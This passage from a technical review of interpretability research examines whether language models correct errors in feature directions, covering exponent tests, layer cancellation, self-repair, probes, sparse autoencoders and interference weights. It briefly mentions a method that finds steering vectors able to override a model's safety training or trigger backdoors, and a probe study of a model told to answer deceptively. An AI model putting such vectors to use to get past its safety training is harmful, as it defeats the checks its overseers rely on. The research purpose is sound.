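At p = 2, the mixture doesn't need to be larger than either direction alone. It must be 4.6% larger at p = 2.3, 12% larger at p = 3 and 41% larger as p goes to infinity. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20°, the mixture breaks it at 21° for p = 2.3 and at 29° as p goes to infinity.

### Why p = 2 is not enough

With p = 2, the sum in the model is a quadratic form, Q(δ) = δᵀAδ for some matrix A. Its contours are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid in d dimensions has at most d perpendicular axes, so it can't single out the more than d directions that superposition requires.

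A quadratic form can't even favor two features over all their mixtures. For any perpendicular directions u and v of length 1,

Q((u + v)/√2) + Q((u − v)/√2) = Q(u) + Q(v).

The two even mixtures therefore get the same average response as the two pure directions, so if one mixture gets less than that average, the other gets more. For p above 2, both mixtures can get less.

In a linear network, p is always 2, because the squared distance at the late layer is a quadratic form in the change. An exponent above 2 for both mixtures is therefore a sign of nonlinear processing, which a correcting layer needs.

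### How the experiment chose its directions

The main runs used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 30 web-text prompts of five tokens each. For each prompt, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the change at layer 40, the second-to-last, then took the median response over the prompts. They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, as a fraction of the smaller of the two peak responses. They had first tried one threshold for all pairs, but the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive ones passed it almost immediately.

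The main candidates were *contrastive directions*. Each is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Of the 33 directions, 14 were for concepts such as wealth, honesty and verb tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. The method makes the two directions in a pair perpendicular, which would distort them if they overlapped much, so the analysis included only the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

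Mixtures of these directions had sensible effects on the text. After the opening "The other day I met someone who", a rotation toward the poverty direction produced text about a man with no money for food, one toward the female direction produced text about a woman with an engagement ring, and one toward a mixture of the two produced text about a homeless woman.

MELBO, the second source of candidates, needs no labeled prompts. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) added a vector of fixed length at an early layer and trained its direction to change later activations as much as possible. With a single prompt, this method found vectors that overrode a model's safety training or triggered backdoors, which are hidden behaviors deliberately trained into a model. Random vectors of the same length usually did no more than rephrase the output.

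The length of the vector matters. Mack also tried eigenvectors of the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the response to very small changes, but they had no interesting effect at any length. A commenter suggested that a vector must be long enough to leave the activation plateau, which would explain why methods based on tiny changes work less well.

The third set of candidates came from an SAE with about 16,000 dictionary directions. There were also three kinds of control. The most demanding are random differences, which are built like contrastive directions but from prompts paired at random. Lee and Heimersheim point out that the difference between two activations is a weighted sum of all the features whose values differ. A random difference is therefore a mixture of many features, but it has the same overall spread as real activations.

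Controls of this kind should give p ≈ 2 even in a network that corrects each feature separately. If two directions are each spread over thousands of features, a mixture of them is spread just as widely and has no disadvantage.

### The measured exponents

The last column gives the extra size that an even mixture would need at the mean exponent.

| Directions | How they are made | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size |
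|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | The 33 most active dictionary directions | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | Trained for a large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Random | Every direction equally likely | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.5% |
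| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 0.5% |

All three kinds of candidate had a mean above 2, and the controls stayed close to 2. The contrastive result is the clearest, since its interval lies well above those of all the controls. The bootstrap resampled directions instead of pairs, so the intervals account for many pairs sharing a direction.

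The SAE result looks inconsistent with an earlier post from the same project, but the two experiments measured different things. *Finding features in transformers* reported that contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones, while SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. The post compared breaking angles directly, whereas the exponent divides each direction by its own breaking angle. A direction to which the model is fairly insensitive can still break the plateau sooner than its mixtures. The choice of SAE directions also differed, since the post mainly used those most active on the prompt.

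### Does the result depend on the set-up?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the contrastive test on five more models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma they also varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the text, the token position and how they measured the response. In one version they added the direction to the activation instead of rotating toward it. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. The result therefore holds across the models and layers tested, though these repetitions covered only contrastive directions.

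In a further test, they gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions toward random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The exponent should have stayed high throughout if some general property of the method had raised it.

To see what exponent true features would give, they used a version of the denoising network with the tanh(x)³ activation function. Its weights were random patterns of 0, 1 and −1 instead of trained ones, and they fitted only two overall scales. The network had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The exponent for true feature directions was between 3 and 3.4, and highest for the network with the most features.

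In an example with 8,192 features, a disturbance along a single feature broke the plateau at a size of 4.1 to 4.3, compared with 4.70 for an even mixture and 5.93 for a typical random direction. When the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, an error of about 37°, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

This is the main reply to the objection that the effect in language models is small. Contrastive directions are probably imperfect estimates of the true features, so 2.3 may be a lower bound. But the network in this check was designed to correct errors feature by feature, has binary features and is far simpler than a language model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the check's exact values. The check shows that the method can detect feature-specific correction, but it doesn't measure how often the method gives false positives.

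### How strong is the evidence?

At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only 4.6% larger, so small errors in the fit matter. The median error of the fitted curves was below 2% in every group, which is small but not negligible beside 4.6%. The MELBO result is weaker still, because its interval begins at 2.01, where the extra size is only 0.2%, and overlaps with the intervals of all three controls.

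MELBO directions are also partly selected for the property under test. Training looks for a peak in the response, and directions close to a peak have a smaller effect whether or not the peak is a feature. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) found that a method based on a linear approximation between layers steers models almost as well as MELBO, and that both steer more strongly than contrastive vectors. Yet contrastive directions had the higher exponent, so the exponent evidently doesn't measure how useful a direction is for steering.

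#### What the two-feature formula leaves out

The fit ignores every feature except the two in the pair, on the grounds that nearly perpendicular features each contribute little, but there may be so many of them that their total contribution is large. In the earlier example of a million features in random directions in 1,024 dimensions, suppose the model is equally sensitive to all of them. If the true exponent is 4, a unit change along one feature contributes 1 to the sum through that feature and about 2.9 through all the others. A unit change along an even mixture of two features contributes 0.5 through those two and the same 2.9 through the rest.

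The mixture would then need to be only about 3.5% larger, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.2. With a true exponent of 3, the fit would give about 2.01. A good fit does not rule this out, because in the first case the true boundary differs from the fitted superellipse by only about 0.3%. This is a second reason why a measured exponent of 2.3 could be lower than the true one. It also makes the measured exponent hard to interpret without knowing the number of features.

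Another possible error would push the exponent up. The mixtures run from one direction to the other, so they include the sum of the two directions but not their difference. In a linear network, if two directions have partly opposite effects on the late layer, their sum has a weaker effect than either alone, even though the network corrects no errors. A cosine of about −0.09 between the two effects is enough to produce p = 2.3.

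The contrastive median exponent was 2.30, but it would have stayed at 2 if opposing and reinforcing effects had been equally common. Cancellation could therefore explain the result only if candidate features systematically opposed each other. Testing the differences as well as the sums would show whether cancellation is the explanation, because in a linear network the opposing and reinforcing effects would average out across the two mixtures.

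#### Does it show superposition?

An exponent above 2 makes it possible for a model to favor more directions than it has dimensions, but doesn't show that it does. The experiment tested about 100 candidate directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. A network with one feature per dimension and a threshold on each would also have an exponent above 2, without any superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they can't show computation in superposition directly. They argue that it requires feature-specific error correction, and they report evidence of such correction. How strongly this evidence supports superposition depends on how often the same pattern appears without superposition. All three toy networks had more features than neurons, so they can't show how often that happens.

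The two researchers also accept that plateaus may reflect learned robustness or a return to a curved surface of normal activations. They reply that candidate features still differ from controls, whatever causes the plateaus, and that the model evidently responds differently to some directions. This is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than that the model corrects errors.

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features without labeled data by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. They found high-exponent directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

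### Evidence since June 2026

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest independent work is the October study of basins by Finlayson and colleagues. They also used differences between average activations as directions, for refusal and for languages, and found separate basins along them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless question about why the sky is blue. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin, and the English one was by far the largest.

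They did not fit an exponent to compare pure directions with mixtures, but basins could also explain the June result. Suppose two neighboring basins lie in perpendicular directions, each behind a flat boundary at a distance of 1. An activation moved along an even mixture of the two directions has to travel 1.41 to reach either boundary, the same distance as if two features had separate thresholds. So the exponent alone isn't enough to tell whether a model corrects each feature or moves activations into the nearest basin.

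The effect of mixing two features might distinguish separate thresholds from basins for single states. Separate thresholds allow both features to switch on together, as in the text about a homeless woman. Basins for single states would allow only one, unless the combination had its own basin. Languages are a poor test because a word is seldom in two languages at once, so a model might allow only one language at a time however it stores its features.

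Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who invented the method, also gave it its most direct challenge. At the suggestion of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, they applied it to the *J-lens*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic. *Global workspace* explains that the J-lens finds, for each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's model Claude, the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can use these patterns to identify words in Claude's internal activity that it is not currently reading or writing.

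The follow-up used Qwen3.6-27B, in which other researchers had reproduced many of Anthropic's main results. It changed activations at layer 36 of 64 and tested 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words. Only one pair of English words met the usual limit of 0.1 on cosine similarity, so the follow-up relaxed the limit to 0.25. The J-lens directions behaved like non-features, while contrastive directions in the same model again had exponents above 2.

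Ferreira da Silva concluded that the result is a reason to trust the J-lens less if the exponent reliably identifies features, but also a reason to trust the exponent less, since the J-lens seems to work well in other respects. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports compelling evidence that the J-lens gives access to a kind of working memory, and describes it as likely to be a useful but limited tool in practice.

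Both methods could still be right. Many different features can make a word more likely later in a text, and the J-lens direction for that word may add them together. Such a direction would help predict what the model is about to write, but as a mixture of features it should have an exponent near 2.

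## Layers and heads that offset one another in language models

The exponent in the previous section is only informative if the candidate directions are well chosen. Researchers can avoid that choice by studying whole components. They examine how one layer's output relates to the next layer's, or how a model responds when they remove an attention head, one of the units that run in parallel in an attention block. They often call the offsetting they find "correction" or "repair", but it can serve several purposes.

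### Backup, cancellation and restoration

*Backup* means that one component takes over when another fails. *Cancellation* means that a component subtracts part of what another has written. *Restoration* means that a layer returns a corrupted feature to its earlier value, which is error correction in the strict sense.

When a component fails, another can preserve the model's answer without restoring the missing output. To test for this kind of backup, a researcher removes a component, then repeats the test while holding the suspected backup at its normal output. If the model does much worse the second time, the backup was compensating for the loss.

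Cancellation and restoration both shrink errors, so a test to tell them apart also has to include a signal. Suppose two texts differ in one feature and their activations, A and B, are 10 units apart. A researcher makes a damaged copy of A by adding a random error of length 3.

| | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to its damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 3 |
| After layers that halve every difference | 5 | 1.5 |
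| After layers that restore A | 10 | 0.5 |

Halving every difference leaves the error at 30% of the signal, while restoration reduces it to 5%. A linear layer could still pass this test by deleting every direction except the one that separates A from B, so the researcher should also vary the size of a change along a single feature. Linear cancellation removes the same fraction of the change whatever its size, but a restoring layer removes small changes and keeps large ones, because a large change leads to another valid state.

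### Adjacent layers write against each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found cancellation between neighboring layers in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. A layer's contribution is the vector that its attention and MLP blocks together add to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens, was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The contributions of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed the same way.

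Chance can't explain these values. When Patrawala and colleagues compared adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B on *different* tokens, the similarity averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.2 is six standard deviations below that average. But the layers only partly oppose each other. At −0.2, 4% of the squared length of a layer's contribution points against the previous layer's contribution. If the two contributions are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first.

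The opposition develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of its training. By 21%, opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. In the finished Llama model, the amount of opposition also depended on the text. If a similarity below −0.1 counts as opposition, about 12 pairs of adjacent layers opposed each other on a line break and about eight on the word "sustainability". Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one pair.

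Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer reacts to the one before it by multiplying the earlier layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2. The similarity became more negative as the factor rose, almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the similarity could turn positive, meaning that the next layer partly supplied what was missing.

They also examined which parts of a contribution the next layer opposes. The layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes its response to very small changes, gives each direction a value (an eigenvalue of the matrix's symmetric part). At −1 the layer cancels a small change along that direction, at 0 it leaves the change alone, and above 0 it strengthens the change. For the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's output, the values clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer cancels changes along some of these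 directions and strengthens them along others. Where adjacent layers did not oppose each other, the values clustered near 0. A value of −1 doesn't mean the information is lost, because the layer may write it again in another direction.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove those that don't fit. While processing a group of digits in a long number, for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this *propose-and-reject* hypothesis. If it is right, the mechanism chooses between possible interpretations rather than restoring a corrupted feature, since the rejected candidates are not damaged versions of the right one.

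Normalization offers a simpler explanation. Most blocks rescale their input, so their outputs don't depend on the residual stream's magnitude. They may therefore add too much, and later blocks may then remove the excess. This is probably not the whole cause, because the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize the blocks' outputs.

The nearly linear response fits cancellation better than restoration, since a restoring layer would respond differently to small and large changes. Cancellation could also help explain why blocks in Qwen3-32B counteracted rounding errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 values were negative, and such a layer would probably damp many errors without distinguishing them from signals.

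### Self-repair after damage

Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, its average or its output on another text. If the rest of the model then makes up for part of the loss, researchers call it *self-repair*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described an early case in GPT-2 small, which can complete "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to" with "Anna". Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because several other heads, called "backup name movers", increased that preference more than before, and two "negative name movers", which normally reduce it, reduced it less.

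*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads. They lower the score of a name that earlier heads have begun to predict, so removing the name movers also removes some of this cancellation. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers and found that another layer compensated. Their models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so models can develop such self-repair without being trained with parts missing. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one name mover increased with fine-tuning on the name task. It suggested dropout as a cause but did not test this.

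In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the correct next token. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

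Part of this self-repair comes from normalization alone. The model divides the final residual stream by its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the removed head's direct effect was 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges everything by 2%. The logit then changes by

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31,

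so normalization has made up 0.19 of the 0.5. In many layers, Rushing and Nanda found that it made up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair itself, which is a different quantity.

Another part of self-repair comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a neuron subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that a head adds, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the total falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into states that no text would produce, so self-repair may be a side effect of other mechanisms.

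#### Do backups lie idle?

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the backup name movers as dormant until the main heads fail. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57, so these heads pass the test for backup. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, so normalization was not the main cause. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also reproduced the backup effect by removing whole groups of heads, using 256 pairs of names in a single sentence template.

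Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that compensate for a weakened signal respond in proportion to the change rather than switching on. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's judgment of whether a statement is true. They changed this signal in steps from normal to fully reversed and measured the contributions of 81 later units, such as single neurons. The contributions of 68 units changed almost linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 contributed more as it weakened. Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted the results at two intermediate levels fairly well. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded almost linearly, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened.

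Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

The two accounts of backup conflict less than their wording suggests. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a "counterweight" if its contribution rises as the earlier signal falls, even if that contribution was already positive. The backup name movers fit that description. They were not completely idle in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57, and their contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. The straight lines are also evidence against a threshold, at least within the normal range of the signal and for the one judgment Ahmad and colleagues studied in detail.

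### Recovery from damaged text

Garg and Beck (2026) came closer to testing restoration in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained small transformers without MLPs on clean number sequences, then replaced some numbers at test time. The models often still predicted the right next number. In a ten-layer model, success depended on how similar the activation at the last position was to its value for the undamaged sequence. At a given level of damage, this similarity separated successes from failures with a score of 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

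An activation can be close to the clean state because it never moved far from it. A sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 repeats its rule at every step, so a model can work out the answer from the undamaged numbers, much as a repetition code survives the loss of one copy. Garg and Beck also replaced activations in the damaged run with those from the clean run. In the first layer, replacing them at damaged positions had about 20 times the effect of replacing them at undamaged ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in late layers almost all of the effect came from the last position. The effects of the damage therefore move through the network, but this doesn't show that any layer removes them.

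Experiments on five language models with up to about 32 billion parameters showed a similar movement. Failed predictions also responded less linearly to the damage than successful ones. This would fit a model with a stable region around each valid state, which only large errors push it out of. But a model that became more sensitive far from normal activations could behave the same way.

### Heads that detect repeated tokens

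A model could also make errors when checking whether a token has appeared before. *The Anxiety of Influence* found four heads in GPT-2 small that attended to repeated tokens at least 51 times as strongly as to unrepeated ones. The paper then measured how often each head responded to a new token as if it were a repeat, using 200-token texts that varied in their number of distinct tokens. In the table, L1H11 means head 11 in layer 1.

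| Different tokens | L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

Only L1H11 follows the error curve of a Bloom filter, with a reported fit of R² = 1.0 and a capacity of about five bits. The fit is weaker evidence than its R² suggests, because three of the five data points are at 100%, which leaves two informative points to determine two parameters. The fitted number of hash functions is also 0.86, although a real filter needs at least one. A simpler explanation fits nearly as well. If each different token had an independent 18% chance of causing a false response, the error rate would be 63% with five tokens and 98% with 20.

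L0H1 and L0H5 do not follow the curve. *The Anxiety of Influence* calls them high-capacity filters because they have 64 dimensions, and a 64-bit Bloom filter holding 180 tokens would be wrong more than 94% of the time. But a Bloom filter merges all its items into one row of bits, whereas an attention head compares the current token with each earlier one separately, so the 64-bit limit doesn't apply and the low error rates are not surprising. L3H0 is not a membership tester. Its original error curve came from changes in text length, and the paper reclassified it after controlling for length.

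The other three heads do detect repeats, but *Interpretability in the Wild* had already described heads of this type. They probably have other functions too. Replacing the outputs of all four candidates with their averages increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 9.3% on sentences with repeats and 13.0% on sentences without them.

These heads detect repeats, but the study did not test whether any later layer corrects their errors. A later layer could in principle compare the heads and ignore a false response from L1H11 when the more accurate heads disagree.

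### Noticing a mistake in written output

A model can also correct itself in what it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, added an irrelevant SAE direction to models' activations while they answered questions. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B began off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Setting 26 SAE features linked to off-topic text to zero reduced the larger model's rate to 2.8%.

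This correction works through the text, since the model can take a mistake it has already written into account when it writes later tokens. The disturbance remains in the activations, and one corrected answer about probability still mentioned a law of optics. To distinguish this correction from restoration, a researcher could stop later tokens from attending to the mistaken passage. That should prevent the correction but not affect layers that restore features within a single token's activations.

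## What error correction would do to interpretability tools, and how tools could detect it

Most interpretability tools examine one direction, component or connection at a time. If a tool changes one of these in a network that corrects errors, later layers may undo the change, so the part can look unimportant even though the network relies on it. Such a network also carries false values and false connections that later layers suppress, and these can look like parts of the computation. No one seems to have run the standard tools on a network with a known correcting layer, so we have to infer many of the tools' likely mistakes from theory and related experiments.

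### Probes

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but the next layer may be unable to extract it or may not use it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that reading features linearly can take many more dimensions than storing them. If at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear algorithm can recover every value from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear read-offs that stay within a fixed error for every choice of active features need on the order of k² log m dimensions, and no design can improve on this by much more than a factor of log k. For a million features with 16 active, the two expressions come to about 180 and 3,500, ignoring constants. Adding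 a bias and a ReLU to each read-off doesn't remove this difference. A network can therefore store a feature that its next layer can't reliably read, although an elaborate probe could find it. The difference comes from unlucky combinations of features. For random combinations, the widths Li and colleagues derived grow only as k log m.

Error correction should widen the difference between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 0.1, and interference adds a typical error of 0.02. A linear probe with a cut-off of 0.05 is right more than 99% of the time. But if the next layer applies the two-ReLU function g from the first section, which sets everything below 0.25 to zero, the network never uses the feature. Probes can also find results that no layer has computed. As Newgas points out, if a layer stores sparse binary features in random enough directions,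 a linear probe can approximate any Boolean function of them.

The direction that reads a feature can also differ from the direction that writes it. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). Taking the dot product with (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference from "happy", but it lies at 45° to the direction that writes "cat". Garg and colleagues show that the two directions can be almost perpendicular, so adding a probe's direction to an activation may be a poor way to switch on the feature the probe reads.

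Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features once by their alignment with the probe and once by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

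The low figure for probe-only features probably means that the model makes little use of them. In an error-correcting network, it could also mean that later layers restored what the researchers removed. Measuring whether the features reappear in later layers would separate the two explanations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similarly ambiguous results for a recurrent network that solves puzzles. Removing probe directions changed the network's behavior little. Removing SAE features did more damage, but random SAE features mattered as much as the top-ranked ones. Redundancy could explain this, but so could general damage to the network's state.

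### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE could list leftover interference as a feature. Two features that are active together produce the same interference each time, so training may give that pattern its own dictionary entry. The entry would describe a real pattern in the activations that the next correcting layer erases. An SAE could also hide redundancy. Whether a feature occupies one neuron or five, its activity lies along one direction, so the dictionary needs only one entry. Testing these predictions requires a network whose features and corrections are known in advance.

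Perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the network's real features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that vary along a single direction v. An SAE can reproduce them with two dictionary directions on either side of v whose components perpendicular to v cancel, and infinitely many pairs work. If each direction lies 80° from v, two such dictionaries can both reconstruct every activation exactly even though the directions in one have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with those in the other. Removing one direction of a pair leaves the other's perpendicular component uncanceled. In this example, that component is about 2.8 times as long as the original activation, so a researcher would see a large effect from removing a "feature" that the network does not have.

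#### What the error term contains

Researchers who trace circuits through SAE features usually keep the reconstruction error as an unexplained error term. In an error-correcting network, this term might contain thousands of small false values, too many for a sparse dictionary to represent. Later layers would filter these values out, so omitting them should not hurt the network's performance.

The evidence is mostly against this. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* split SAE error into a part that a linear formula can predict and a part that it can't. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in larger SAEs of equal sparsity, and an SAE trained on it found less interpretable features. Both results are consistent with the unpredictable part being leftover interference. But it was not harmless, because leaving it out raised the model's loss in proportion to its size,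 just as leaving out the predictable part did.

Another experiment suggests that error terms carry part of the computation. Researchers gave Gemma-2-2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They scored the intact model as 1 and a model with all its components fixed at their averages as 0. When they fixed the error terms at their averages at the last token in all but the last two layers, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring 25 SAE features in each of layers 18 and 19 brought it back to about 0.8. The earlier error terms therefore seem to help produce these later features.

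Averaging the terms may also have put the model into an unnatural state, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers copied error terms from a sentence with a singular subject, the model shifted toward the singular verb. The terms could contain partial results, features the SAEs missed, or redundant copies. Removing them from a few consecutive layers usually had a small effect, but removing them from eight had a much larger one. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would the ordinary accumulation of damage.

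In contrast, *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that writing an SAE's reconstruction back into a model can lower the loss, which would make sense if the reconstruction removed interference. But the method also selects which layer to rewrite, and using the same selection rule with SAEs trained separately for each layer did not reproduce the effect. The improvement may therefore come from how the method trains the SAE and selects the layer, rather than from removing interference.

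### Removing and patching components

Suppose five neurons each carry a copy of a feature, and the next layer averages them and applies g.

| Neurons still working | Average | Output after g |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Removing any one of the five neurons has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Patching one neuron back in when all five are off fails too, because the output stays at zero. Self-repair in language models can cause the same mistake with whole attention heads.

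Tools could look for redundancy by removing components in groups, but interactions between components are common and have many causes. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) predicted how a model responds when several SAE features change together. Adding up the effects of single features left an estimated residual of 0.64 on one benchmark, and including a term for each pair reduced it to 0.39. If two components are redundant, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing two inputs to an AND should do less damage than that sum, because removing either one already destroys the result.

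### Interference weights

Researchers can also try to read a circuit directly from a network's weights by calculating *virtual weights*, which give the strength of the direct connection between two features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a problem with this approach. If features overlap, the connections between them overlap too, so some virtual weights exist only because the network has too few dimensions.

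#### The two toy models

They began with the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study storage. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

We can also regard this as a simple circuit in superposition, meant to connect every feature to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. Ideally, U would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but 20 dimensions are too few for that, so many of the 9,900 weights between different features are not zero.

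The first section's example of three features at 120° to each other shows what these weights do. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −½ to the other two. If one feature is active, the −½ weights have no effect, because the ReLU removes negative values. If two are active, each with a value of 1, the output for each is 0.5 instead of 1, and removing the −½ weights between them would correct the error.

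In this simple network, the real weights are larger than the others, so a cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case in which the network has to learn

y = ReLU(Ax + v).

Here A connects 128 input features to 128 outputs. It consists of eight separate blocks of 16 features, and only about 10% of the possible connections within each block exist, so A has about 205 connections on average. The trained network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions, and it has 16,384 virtual weights. The virtual weights that match connections in A overlap in size with the false ones, as real and false weights seem to in language models.

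#### Telling real weights from interference

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly what the weight would be without superposition. The second is based on how much the loss changes when a single weight is removed, and they counted a weight as real if the loss rose by more than 0.0001. The two definitions can give different results. If an ideal weight of 0.7 has shrunk to 0.4, the first gives an interference of −0.3, while the whole weight would probably count as real under the second.

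Training a second network from a different random start can also help distinguish real weights from interference weights. In the simple model, the real weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

Both definitions require too much computation for large models, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried four measures that require less: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect weighted toward strongly active targets, and how often it has any effect. These were more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every real weight.

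The removal test also does not account for interactions between weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduced the harder toy model and trained a ranking of its virtual weights by keeping different numbers of them at once. The best subset gave a lower loss than the full set, which confirms that some of the weights together raised the loss.

#### Can researchers ignore them?

Interference weights are actual connections in the network, and one hypothesis holds that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. But they don't help the network do its task, so Olah and colleagues think they probably matter much less for alignment than the weights that do. They say that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that the answer may determine whether anyone can analyze a whole model from its weights.

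*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrites the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favored "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. The weight did little damage because other paths through the network outweighed it.

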